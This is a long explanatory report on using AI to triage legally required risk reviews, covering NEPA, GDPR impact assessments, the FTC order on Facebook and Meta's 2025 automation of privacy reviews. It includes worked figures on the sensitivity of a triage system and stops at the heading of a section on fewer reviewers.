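# Using AI to triage legally required risk reviews while keeping human review meaningful

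## What a mandated risk review is and where AI enters it

A mandated risk review is an examination of possible harm that a law, regulation or order requires before or during an activity. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies since 1970 to consider the environmental effects of their proposed actions, even the approval of a single oil well. European data protection law requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. A review can also be required of a single company through a consent order, a binding settlement in which the company accepts continuing duties to an authority (called a consent decree when a court enters it). One such order, the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*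 (2020), requires Facebook, now Meta, to conduct a privacy review before it implements any new or modified product, service or practice.

All these reviews exist so that somebody looks for harm while the design can still change, and leaves a record that lets an outsider judge how well they looked. The reviews need not remove every risk. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lets an organisation go ahead even with a high risk, provided it consults the ICO first (*How do we do a DPIA?*).

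Large organisations face far more of these reviews than their experts can study closely. Meta faces "tens of thousands" a year, according to Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Organisations therefore triage cases, sorting them by apparent risk to decide which get a full human review. They did this long before AI. Under NEPA, an agency can define a category of actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment, and a "categorical exclusion" then exempts any action in that category from the two fuller levels of study. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, examined about 32,000 energy-related reviews and found that 91% were categorical exclusions. They add that a high share is not a success in itself, because it matters whether agencies exclude the right actions. US agencies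 are now deploying AI to speed up environmental reviews, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Pushes AI Tools To Speed Federal Permitting* (2026).

### One product change, from proposal to launch

Suppose a team at a company that runs a photo-sharing app wants to add a list of "people near you", based on the location of users' phones.

The team starts with an intake form. The product manager writes down what data the feature uses, how long the company will keep them, who can see them and whether any users are children. According to the form, this feature uses approximate location, which the company will keep for thirty days and every account holder can see, and its users include children aged 13 and over. Unless a reviewer checks the software, everyone later in the process will know only what is on this form.

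The reviewer then rates the risk by estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Under the ICO guidance, a significant possibility of very serious harm may be enough for a "high" rating, and so may a high probability of widespread but minor harm. A stranger is unlikely to use the list to find a child on any given day, but the harm would be extremely serious, so the reviewer rates the change high. Some organisations would require a full human review here whatever the estimated risk, because they treat certain features, such as use by children, as mandatory triggers.

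The reviewer then works out the required safeguards. The team must keep under-18s off the list, blur each location to several kilometres and delete it after a day. Someone with the authority to reject the feature makes the decision. The FTC order lists approval, conditional approval and rejection as example outcomes. Here, the company's privacy officer approves the feature on condition that the team builds the safeguards.

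All of this goes into a record. The template in the ICO's *Step 7* has lines for who approved the measures, who accepted the remaining risk, and who accepted or overruled the data protection officer's advice. An organisation that decides to skip the full assessment should also record that decision and its reasons, but an annotated checklist is enough.

The last step is a later check that the software works as the record describes. Canadian government departments, for instance, must fill in a questionnaire when they design a system to automate an administrative decision, and again before launch to confirm that the answers still describe the system that engineers built. Facebook's Messenger Kids, a chat app for under-13s, shows why this check matters. The company told parents that children could talk only to contacts whom a parent had approved. But according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*,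 from June 2018 to July 2019 the Android app did not check whether contacts had approval to chat with one another when a child started a group chat by selecting several of them at once. Facebook had identified the risk and promised the right safeguard, but its code did not fully implement it.

### Four jobs for AI

When a company says it "uses AI in risk review," it may mean that the AI fills in the form, rates the risk, decides whether the product can go ahead, or checks that engineers built the safeguards. Different things go wrong when the AI does each of these jobs badly.

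Filling in the form is the part that product teams most want to be rid of. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of software developers, 14.2% described compliance work as draining without needing much engineering skill, and one complained that a security review "requires a hundred-question survey". There is decent evidence that AI can help. In *Privy* (2025), Lee, Yang and colleagues had 24 practitioners without privacy expertise write assessments of AI product ideas, some with a plain template and some with suggestions from a language model. Thirteen privacy experts judged the risks in the AI-assisted assessments to be more relevant, more severe and more often correct.

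Those ratings concern the risks that people wrote down. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examines the ones left out. It gave five language models descriptions of 73 US federal computer systems, asked for up to ten privacy risks each, and compared the lists with the agencies' published assessments. Its measure, F1, combines the share of a model's risks that match the agency's with the share of the agency's risks that the model finds; 1 would be perfect agreement. The best model scored 0.40, against a little under 0.2 for a baseline that reused another system's assessment. All five models were small, so today's strongest would probably do better, and an agency's list is not definitive. The pattern of omissions is more worrying than the score. The models missed 30.5% of the risks of break-in and unauthorised access, which turn up in almost any system, but 91.2% of the risks that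 people would be unable to see, correct or challenge what an agency held about them. If an AI drafts the form and leaves out such a risk, whoever rates the case has no reason to think of it.

Risk can be rated mechanically without AI. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire mentioned above, 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points in total. The project's score, as a percentage, determines which of four impact levels it falls into, and the level determines the safeguards. Strong mitigation earns a 15% deduction. Anyone can redo the sum and see which answer changed it, which is much harder when a language model reads a free-text proposal and returns "low". One weakness of the Canadian scheme is that officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which lowers the rating when the question is about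 risk.

A risk rating is only advice until somebody attaches a consequence to it. Suppose the company sets an escalation threshold, an estimated level of risk at or above which the system sends a case to a human reviewer (escalation). A case below the threshold is a cleared case, which the system has rated low-risk and let through without a full human review. For cleared cases, the rating is the decision, even if the company describes its AI as a tool that supports experts. Developers in *To Copilot and Beyond* made a similar distinction about risky software changes; 11.6% wanted AI to flag such changes before release, but respondents did not want it to accept risks on its own. Meta's programme has gone further and gives most product teams an "instant decision" once they complete a questionnaire, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and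 Bond, 2025).

Checking that engineers built the safeguards seems the safest job to automate, because a test can usually settle the question, such as whether under-18s appear on the list. In *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs* (2026), Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov report that about half of Meta's roughly 500 privacy requirements now rely on automated verifiers. Many such checks need no AI; a script can confirm that the company's tools can delete a given kind of data. Language models have a role when someone must turn a legal sentence into something testable. In *From Legalese to Logic* (2026), Kirti and Shivalingaiah describe a workflow at Meta that breaks a requirement into engineering tasks, traces which datasets it affects and follows each task through to verification. They list misinterpretation of the requirement among the workflow's failures. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at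 Meta* (2025), Foster, Harper and colleagues had a model plant simulated privacy faults in the company's code and then write tests to catch them. Engineers who reviewed the tests accepted 73% and judged 36% relevant to privacy.

However good these checks become, they test only the safeguards on the list. If the rating was wrong and nobody asked for a necessary safeguard, the product can pass every test and still do harm.

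### Why a wrong "low" is worse than a wrong "high"

When a system rates a harmless change "high", a person reads the case, finds little of concern and lets the change proceed. This can waste a lot of time. A categorical exclusion under NEPA takes days or weeks, according to Zapatka and Landau, while the two fuller levels of study have statutory limits of one year and two years. But the process corrects the mistake, because the high rating sends the case to someone who can see that the rating is wrong.

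A case wrongly rated "low" leaves the queue without a reviewer reading it, and the organisation may learn of the mistake only when harm occurs.

One well-known case, which did not involve AI, comes from offshore drilling. According to a press report in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Exempted BP's Gulf Drilling From Environmental Impact Study*, the Minerals Management Service, then the US regulator of offshore oil, gave BP's Deepwater Horizon operation in the Gulf of Mexico a categorical exclusion on 6 April 2009, after three reviews of the area had found a massive spill unlikely. The rig exploded a year later, killing eleven crew members and spilling large amounts of oil into the Gulf.

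The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* reports that the regulator addressed the well's environmental impacts four times, twice in full impact statements, and concludes that it appears to have followed its own procedure. However, the exclusion applied to the exploration plan, the first stage that involved drilling. We cannot know whether a fuller study would have prevented the blowout, but the "low" rating removed a chance to study this particular well before drilling began. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) recommended that the agency reconsider such exclusions given the growing complexity and risk of deepwater drilling, and that its analyses cover catastrophic spills even where their probability is low.

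### Measuring a triage system

We can measure how often a system makes each mistake by counting cases. In the invented example used here for all the measures, a company has 20,000 reviews a year, 200 of which concern a product or change that would do serious harm. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that carry a serious harm, is therefore 1%. An AI system clears 18,000 cases and escalates the other 2,000.

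Sensitivity is the share of seriously harmful cases that the system escalates. At 95% sensitivity, 190 of the 200 seriously harmful cases reach a person, and the system clears the other 10, which are misses. Of the 18,000 cleared cases, 17,990 are harmless, or 99.94%. At 80% sensitivity, there are 40 misses, and 99.78% of cleared cases are harmless.

Suppose the company stops using the AI and picks the 2,000 cases to escalate at random. One case in ten reaches a person, so reviewers see about 20 of the harmful cases and about 180 are cleared. Even so, about 17,820 of the 18,000 cleared cases, or 99.0%, are harmless.

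| How the company picks the 2,000 cases | Harmful cases escalated | Misses | Harmless share of cleared cases | Harmful share of escalated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with 95% sensitivity | 190 | 10 | 99.94% | 9.5% |
| AI with 80% sensitivity | 160 | 40 | 99.78% | 8.0% |
| By lot | 20 | 180 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

Between the top row and the bottom one the number of misses grows eighteenfold, and the harmless share of cleared cases falls by less than one percentage point. The arithmetic leaves it no room to fall further. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the share of all cases that the system clears, then

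harmless share of cleared cases = 1 − *b*(1 − *s*)/*c*.

When *b* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.9, the subtracted term is at most 0.011, so a system that cleared all 200 harmful cases would still score 98.9%.

So finding that 99% of cleared cases were fine is not, by itself, evidence that the system triages well, because this company would get the same result by clearing cases at random. The share of reviews handled without a person is not evidence either, since it is 90% in every row of the table.

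Sensitivity is the more informative figure, but a company can reach 100% by escalating everything, so it means little without the share of cases escalated. An average can also hide a pattern in the misses. The 10 misses at 95% might be scattered across the company's products, or they might be every case that year in which people could not challenge a decision about them, the kind of risk that the models in Zheng and colleagues' test mostly overlooked. And no real company would know, as the example assumes, that there were 200 harmful cases, because that total includes the ones among the 18,000 that nobody fully reviewed.

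The organisation has a duty to review all 20,000 cases, but people examine only 2,000 of them. What must be true of the system, and of the people around it, for the organisation to have met its duty on the other 18,000?

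## Deciding which parts of a review the law lets a machine do

Whether the company has met its duty on the 18,000 cleared cases depends first on what the duty is. The laws and orders that require risk reviews rarely mention automating them, so searching the text for "AI" or "human" seldom settles anything. Five questions get further:

1. What must the organisation assess, and is there a threshold below which it need not assess anything?
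2. When must it do so: before every change, before certain changes, or at fixed intervals?
3. Who must do it? A duty on the company leaves the company to choose its means, whereas a duty on a particular officer does not. The text may also list people whom the company must consult.
4. What record must the review leave? A list of outcomes is much easier to automate than a set of reasons.
5. Who certifies or tests the work, and what evidence can they rely on?

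The rules on certifying and testing can matter more than the rules on who must do the review, because a person who signs for a system has to find out how well it works. People arguing about automation tend to discuss only who must do the review.

### The FTC order, read closely

In 2019 the US government alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 FTC order by misleading users about their control over their data and by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, among other things. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), required Facebook to pay a $5 billion penalty and consent to a new order. The FTC issued that order in April 2020, and it runs for at least twenty years.

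The FTC order requires a privacy review of every new or modified product, whatever its level of risk, so Meta cannot skip the review for a change that its AI rates low-risk. It has to argue that the automated process is itself the review. The order says a review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards that control those risks, and whether the notice to users (and their consent, if necessary) is sufficient. An outsider can test Meta's claim by checking whether the process assessed all of these in a case it cleared. A model that returns only a score fails this test because it has not assessed whether the company told users enough.

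The FTC order covers fewer kinds of harm than Meta's own programme. It concerns the privacy, confidentiality and "integrity" of information, and defines integrity as protection from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. Meta uses "integrity" for a category that includes violent content and the spread of falsehoods, according to Allyn and Bond, whose documents showed the company considering automating reviews in that category too. The order does not require those reviews. If any law restricts how Meta automates them, it is more likely to be a European or British law on online platforms.

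The FTC order also requires a written report, the Privacy Review Statement, for anything that presents a "material risk". The order's examples include a completely new product, a material change in how the company collects, uses or shares data, a product directed to minors, and anything involving health, financial, biometric or similarly sensitive information. The statement must cover the data, the notice and consent, the risks, and the safeguards in place or still needed. It must also list any other known safeguard the company did not adopt and each reason why.

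The "people near you" list would need a statement because it is completely new, whatever risk a model estimated. The order's examples work much like mandatory triggers, except that they require the company to write a document and do not expressly require a person to read the case. A person or system still has to decide whether a modification is "material". If a material modification is wrongly judged not to be, the company writes no statement and no reasons, and the case is left out of the summary that goes to the chief executive.

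The company is responsible for conducting the review. It must also designate one or more qualified employees as compliance officers to coordinate and be responsible for the privacy programme. One of them must be the chief privacy officer for product, and the company can remove a compliance officer only if a majority of a committee of independent directors votes to do so. The order does not require these officers to read individual reviews.

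The company must document each reviewed product that it implements, along with the product's safeguards and the review's "decision or recommendation". Every quarter, the compliance officers send the chief executive and an outside assessor a report that summarises the Privacy Review Statements, attaches each one in full, and lists every privacy decision made that quarter. At tens of thousands of reviews a year, that list would have thousands of lines.

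The compliance officers and the chief executive then certify to the FTC, also quarterly, that the programme complies in all material respects and that the company has corrected or disclosed every material failure they know of. The order names Mark Zuckerberg as the signatory for as long as he runs the company. He may rely only on personal knowledge, the quarterly summaries and incident reports, and sub-certifications from "knowledgeable personnel" who implement the programme. None of this requires a person to review any given case. But a model cannot supply a sub-certification, and an employee who has never seen the triage system's error rate has little basis for giving one.

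The assessor is an independent professional who reports every two years on how effective each part of the programme is. The report must identify the specific evidence for its findings, including any sampling and testing, and explain why it is sufficient. No finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations by [Facebook's] management". So if Meta tells the assessor that its AI clears only low-risk changes, the assessor needs other evidence to support that finding. The assessor can sample cases from the quarterly list of decisions, which the company must hand over at least 21 days before the directors' committee meets.

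The FTC order classes the privacy review itself as one of the programme's safeguards. The company must test the effectiveness of its safeguards at least once a year and modify the programme based on the results. If the company revises a safeguard partway through an assessment period, the assessor must judge the revised version for the time it was in effect and separately explain the basis for that judgement. Handing most reviews from people to an AI system looks very much like such a revision.

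### Does the order demand human reviewers?

Current and former Meta employees told Allyn and Bond that the company's agreement with the FTC had made privacy reviews compulsory. Allyn and Bond reported separately that people used to conduct almost all of these reviews, but that may only have been the company's practice. Press accounts of Meta's automation have sometimes treated the agreement as requiring human-led reviews.

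The clause on product reviews does not use the word "human" or "manual". Other parts of the order specify a method. The company must monitor outside apps through measures that include "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans", and must search its data warehouse for unprotected passwords with "regular automated scans". The drafters evidently knew how to require a person or a machine, but did not do so for product reviews. The phrase "manual reviews" also suggests that a review need not be manual, or the adjective would be redundant.

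One could also read the same phrase to mean that people "review" while machines "scan", so that "review" alone means human review. This reading has some force because the parties negotiated the order in 2019, when no software could read a product proposal and weigh its risks. US Supreme Court precedent gives each side some support. In *United States v. Armour & Co.* (1971), the Court held that courts must find the scope of a consent decree within its "four corners" and not in the purposes of one party. In *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co.* (1975), which concerned an FTC consent order, it allowed courts to consider the circumstances of the agreement and any technical meaning the words had for the parties. The FTC could therefore try to prove that both sides understood a privacy review as work that people do. Without such proof, the order's text does not fully support the press claim.

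Some of Meta's critics have not relied on a human-review requirement either. In October 2025, 36 organisations objected to Meta's plan to use people's conversations with its chatbots to personalise advertising. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published their letter, *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), which summarises the order as requiring a detailed assessment of each new or modified practice, documented safeguards, records and an independent check. The signatories called for a comprehensive assessment and for the FTC to examine it, but did not argue that a person had to write the assessment.

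The 2020 order still binds Meta, but its wording could change. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaching the order and proposed to tighten it, partly by barring new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied. Every launch would then have depended on an outside professional's judgement of the programme, but not on an outside review of each product. Meta disputes the agency's power to reopen the settlement, and an appeals court let the challenge proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). The government argues that Meta settled knowing that the law allows the FTC to modify its own orders, as quoted in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). In November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the DC federal court has exclusive jurisdiction,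 as Law360 reported in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

### Data protection impact assessments

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has a threshold where the FTC order has none. Article 35 requires an assessment only where processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, and lists three cases that always need one:

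- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of sensitive or criminal-record data
- large-scale systematic monitoring of public places

National authorities must publish lists of other types of processing that need an assessment, and may publish lists of types that do not. One assessment can cover a set of similar operations with similar high risks.

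Under the GDPR, triage determines whether the duty to carry out an assessment applies at all, so a low rating can lawfully mean that no assessment takes place. The organisation must still record that outcome. *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide by Helbing, derives this requirement from the GDPR's general duty of accountability. A system that clears cases without leaving a record would not meet the requirement, even if every rating were right.

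Once a full assessment is due, Article 35 requires a description of the processing, an assessment of its necessity and proportionality, an assessment of the risks, and the measures to address them. The organisation is responsible for the assessment, but it must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and, where appropriate, the views of the people whose data it will process. Nobody has to certify the result, but the regulator can check it, and low risk ratings offer little protection. FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks low and was still fined under Article 35, as Rijo notes in *DPIA* (2026).

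This is still the law in late 2026, although EU governments have agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must now negotiate the changes with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The form of the record is changing sooner. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted a common template in April 2026, according to its *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The EDPB said that after a consultation that closed in June, the national authorities would adopt the final version or make their own templates compatible with it. Standard headings make it easier to have a model draft the text, but they don't change who must do the thinking.

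### Platforms in the EU and the UK

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. They must do so every year and before deploying any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and publish a report on the results.

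Article 34 places all this on the company, and most of the limits on automation are in other provisions. Article 41 assigns duties to people. It requires a compliance function independent of the operational side of the business, staffed by suitably qualified officers whose tasks include ensuring that the company identifies and properly reports all the risks. The company's management body must also be "actively involved in the decisions related to risk management". An independent auditor examines compliance every year.

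Meta seems to have treated Europe separately. According to an internal announcement seen by Allyn and Bond, the company's Irish headquarters kept responsibility for decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU. That doesn't tell us whether people or software would make the ratings there.

Section 9 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services on which users can encounter one another's content to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk of illegal content. Section 11 requires the same for risks to children if children are likely to use the service. Providers must keep both assessments up to date and carry out a further one before making any significant change to the service's design or operation. Section 23 requires a written record of how the provider carried out the assessment and what it found, so the regulator, Ofcom, can examine the method as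 well as the findings. A provider that used a model would have to describe the model's part in the work.

The phrase "suitable and sufficient" comes from British workplace safety law, where a separate regulation requires employers to appoint competent people to help them comply. Sections 9 and 11 contain no such requirement. Ofcom's codes of practice do recommend that providers name a senior person accountable for compliance, but this is different from having that person carry out the assessment.

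### California's named reviewers

California's rules on privacy risk assessments took effect on 1 January 2026. They list the activities a business must assess before starting them, including selling personal information, processing sensitive personal information, and using automated technology for significant decisions about people. A business must assess a listed activity even if its AI model rates that activity low-risk. It must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For activities already under way when the rules took effect, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

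Employees whose jobs involve the processing must take part in the assessment. The report must weigh the benefits against the harms and list the names and positions of those who reviewed or approved it, except lawyers who gave legal advice. At least one person listed must have the authority to help decide whether the processing goes ahead. From April 2028, an executive directly responsible for the assessments must submit a summary to the state's privacy agency and attest, under penalty of perjury, that the information is true.

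A Californian business can let a model draft the whole report, but it must name a person as the reviewer. The rules do not specify how long that person must spend on the report, and a name is weak evidence that anyone considered its contents.

### When the text does not mention automation

Legal silence about automation arguably permits it, because most of these provisions oblige a company to assess, and a company can only act through employees, contractors or software. Nobody thinks an organisation breaks Article 35 by adding up risk scores in a spreadsheet. Lawmakers can require a named person at a particular step, as California's did. The other texts mostly set a standard of quality, in words like "diligently" or "suitable and sufficient", and if an automated assessment meets that standard, it is hard to say which requirement the company has broken. The FTC order also requires the company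 to adjust its programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods", although it means methods for controlling risks, which are not quite the same as methods for finding them.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argue instead that a risk assessment requires understanding the social setting in which people will use a product. They say that an AI model can only repeat the patterns of earlier assessments, so it cannot identify new risks, and that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve the same things. They add that a company's leaders make its policy decisions and cannot hand accountability for them to a machine.

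The claim about new risks is too sweeping. Practitioners in Lee and colleagues' experiment wrote better assessments with a language model's help, and current systems do much more than match a proposal to an old one. The worry about training on a company's own approvals is more serious, but it is about quality and does not show that automation is unlawful in itself. If a system misses risks, its assessments may not be "suitable and sufficient", and a regulator can show that with evidence, as it would for careless human reviewers.

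The point about accountability has more legal force, though how much depends on the duty. Words that call for judgement, such as "necessity and proportionality", only weakly imply that a person must do the judging, since a model can write out the weighing and the company can adopt it as its own. But the company has a problem if a regulator asks why it thought an intrusion was proportionate and it can only answer that the system returned "low".

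Consultation is harder to automate because it requires an exchange with a particular person. If an organisation's software completes a full GDPR assessment without anyone consulting the data protection officer, the organisation has broken Article 35, however good the document is. But the organisation must consult the officer only "when carrying out" an assessment, so if the system wrongly decides that a case falls below the threshold, the officer may never hear of it.

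Personal certification requires a person, but that person does not have to have read each case. California's executive attests to the information about the assessments, and Meta's chief executive certifies that the privacy programme complies. Similarly, a chief executive can sign a company's accounts without checking every invoice, provided that the company has controls and somebody tests them. The equivalent for triage is knowing how often the system clears a seriously harmful case, which a signatory cannot learn from the share of reviews that the AI handled.

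That leaves a good deal of room for automating individual cases, but much less for automating the choice of which cases to automate. The GDPR's separate restrictions on automated decisions change little here, because they protect the people a decision is about, and a product review is a decision about a product.

The table applies these readings to the four jobs AI might do. "Open to AI" means nothing in the text calls for a person at that step. "Open with a human decision" means AI can prepare the work, but the text gives a person a role in the outcome. "Unclear" means the wording supports either reading.

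| Instrument | Filling in the form | Rating the risk | Deciding whether to go ahead | Checking the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order on Facebook | Open to AI | Unclear: the company must assess every change, but the order does not fix the method | Unclear: the review must produce a decision or recommendation, from nobody in particular | Open to AI, subject to the assessor's own checks |
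| GDPR, Article 35 | Open to AI | Unclear at the threshold; open with a human decision in a full assessment, because the data protection officer must advise | Unclear: the officer advises, but the article does not assign the decision | Open to AI |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 (with Article 41) | Open to AI | Open with a human decision: compliance officers must ensure that the company identifies all the risks | Open with a human decision: management must be actively involved | Open to AI, subject to a yearly independent audit |
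| Online Safety Act, sections 9 and 11 | Open to AI | Unclear: the assessment must be "suitable and sufficient" | Unclear: a significant change needs a prior assessment, but the sections do not require anyone's approval | Open to AI |
| California's risk assessment rules | Open to AI, if the employees involved in the processing take part | Open with a human decision: the report must name its reviewers | Open with a human decision: a reviewer must have a say in whether to proceed | Open to AI |

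## Meta's automated product reviews under its FTC order

Until 2025, people carried out nearly all the product reviews that Meta's FTC order requires. Since then, the company has been moving most of them to an automated system. To judge whether this has made the reviews better or worse, we need to know how good the human reviews were, because human reviewers miss things too.

### When people ran the reviews

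Allyn and Bond report that under the old system, risk assessors had to approve every new feature before it reached users. In May 2023, Meta said in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* that it reviewed an average of 1,200 products and features a month. It expected to have spent more than $5 billion on its privacy programme by the end of that year. By 2025 it put the total at over $8 billion, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. The money paid for engineering as well as reviews, so we can't infer from it how much attention each product got.

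The consulting firm Protiviti became the order's independent assessor. Its first report covered the programme's first six months, from October 2020 to April 2021. The report found that the "key foundational elements" of an effective programme were in place but varied in maturity, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. It also found that the company had substantial work left and would have to invest more. In its covering letter to the FTC, Facebook stressed the foundational elements and described the remaining work as maturing and strengthening the programme.

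The FTC drew a much harsher conclusion from the same report. In May 2023 it began trying to tighten the order by issuing an *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. In it, the FTC argued that the most serious deficiencies and the number of gaps posed substantial risks to the public, and that Meta appeared not to have set up an effective privacy programme.

The public documents do not show what was wrong with the product reviews themselves. The order to show cause has a heading for "Privacy Review", Meta's name for these reviews, but the space beneath it is blank. More than forty pages of the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* are also blank, including those where the detailed findings on reviews should be. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* points out that the public copy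 of Protiviti's report omits even the number of documents Protiviti read and people it interviewed.

The blank pages in the FTC's findings end with a single fragment of testimony. In it, a witness explains that it is hard to be certain a feature has never touched a given piece of data, because someone has to check a long list of little-used systems. The fragment comes just before the findings on outside developers, so it probably belongs to the findings on product reviews. If so, one problem may have been that reviewers could not get reliable facts about the products they were reviewing. An AI that relies on the same facts would have the same problem.

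The FTC's public allegations are more specific about faulty software. Besides the Messenger Kids group chats, they cover Facebook's April 2018 promise to stop an app from receiving a user's non-public data once the user had not used it for 90 days. Some apps kept receiving data until a Facebook engineer noticed the fault in June 2020. Meta replies that the fault never overrode anyone's privacy settings and only let apps keep their access for longer than the company's own voluntary limit. In both cases, Facebook had chosen a safeguard and then failed to build it properly. Both faults came before October 2020, the deadline for setting up the new privacy programme, so they are weak evidence of how well reviewers judged risk under it.

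In its full answer in April 2024, Meta argued that the gaps the assessor found could not be violations in themselves, because the order instructs the assessor to look for gaps (Meta, 2024). It said that the assessor had seen only the first six months of a twenty-year order, that most of the gaps concerned processes the order did not require, and that Meta had since fixed them all to the assessor's satisfaction. It also complained that the FTC acted hours before FTC staff were due to hear the assessor's newer findings, and said that the FTC had not identified any actual harm to users.

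Meta filed a supporting report in which Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes wrote that the number of gaps in a compliance programme is not a useful measure of how well it works. That seems right, since a hundred gaps in paperwork could matter less than one type of product that reviewers never look at properly. But the same reasoning limits what Meta can claim from the assessor's praise, because good foundations don't show how many harmful products the reviewers stopped.

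The argument about harm is weaker. A review is supposed to find a harm before it happens, and people often cannot tell when a company has misused their data. Meta's best evidence would be the 2023 assessment, which it quotes as finding that the company was "effectively addressing previous weaknesses", but the public has only the passages Meta chose, some of them with words removed. In a heading in a companion filing, Meta (2024) claims that its Privacy Review exceeds the order's requirements and is effective, but the argument under that heading is redacted too. The public has little more than a heading from each side about the quality of the human reviews.

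There is no published figure for the share of serious risks that human reviewers caught, which an AI system would have to match. Neither Meta nor its critics can therefore show from public evidence whether the automated reviews catch more or fewer of these risks than people did.

### The 2025 redesign

The first public sign of the change came in February 2025, when, according to eMarketer, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches. In March, Protti, the chief privacy officer, told staff that Meta was "empowering product teams". The new process spread through the company in April and May.

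An internal slide obtained by Allyn and Bond describes the review process. A product team completes a questionnaire about its project and in most cases then gets an "instant decision" from the AI, which identifies the areas of risk and lists the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met them. Human review no longer happens by default, but the product team can choose to request it, for instance if the project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

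According to the documents, Meta planned to soon automate "up to 90%" of its risk assessments. No published figure shows what share the company reached. If it automated 90% of its 2023 workload, the system would handle about 13,000 products and features a year and people would review about 1,400.

Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". This could be true if about nine in ten of its product changes are low-risk, which is not absurd, since US agencies put a similar share of energy projects through their lightest form of environmental review. But Allyn and Bond say that the automated group would include critical updates to Meta's algorithms, new safety features and changes to how people may share content. The documents also show that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.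 If Meta rates such changes as low-risk, it needs good evidence that its ratings are right.

An instant decision can also come with requirements. If the AI leaves out a necessary one, such as keeping children off the "people near you" list, the team can meet the rest and launch without any reviewer seeing the omission.

Allyn and Bond's sources objected most to the role of the product teams. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first, since Meta evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

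This objection would hold even if the AI were very good. A team has no reason to ask for human review of a new risk it doesn't recognise, and even when it recognises one, asking for review means slowing its own launch. Allyn and Bond don't describe the AI sending a case to a reviewer against the team's wishes. Meta could fix much of this by letting the system, or a list of mandatory triggers, require human review even when the team doesn't want it.

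A former executive said that launching more products faster with less scrutiny meant "creating higher risks", and an employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She thought automation could cut duplicated work and that people "can only do so much in a period of time", but she wanted human checks on the system.

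Meta's main reply to the critics was that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. This is the right kind of check, because the risks that automation misses are in those projects. But the company did not say how many decisions it audits, how it picks them or how many turn out to be wrong.

In June 2025 Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote on LinkedIn that the tool flags the legal and policy requirements that apply to a product and takes no part in decisions about risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. This is hard to reconcile with a slide that promises an instant decision. Sherman may have meant that the AI only matches a project to requirements that people wrote in advance. But if a team can launch once it has met those requirements, selecting them has much the same effect as making a decision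 about risk.

Meta's Irish headquarters kept the decisions on EU products but could use the same software, although some later reports treated the European Union as exempt from the change. When Meta wrote in 2025 that language models were outperforming people "for select policy areas", it was describing the moderation of posts. Success at moderation is not evidence that the product reviews work, because a moderator compares a post with an existing rule and may see thousands of similar posts, while a product reviewer has to predict what people will do with a feature that nobody has used yet.

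### Fewer reviewers

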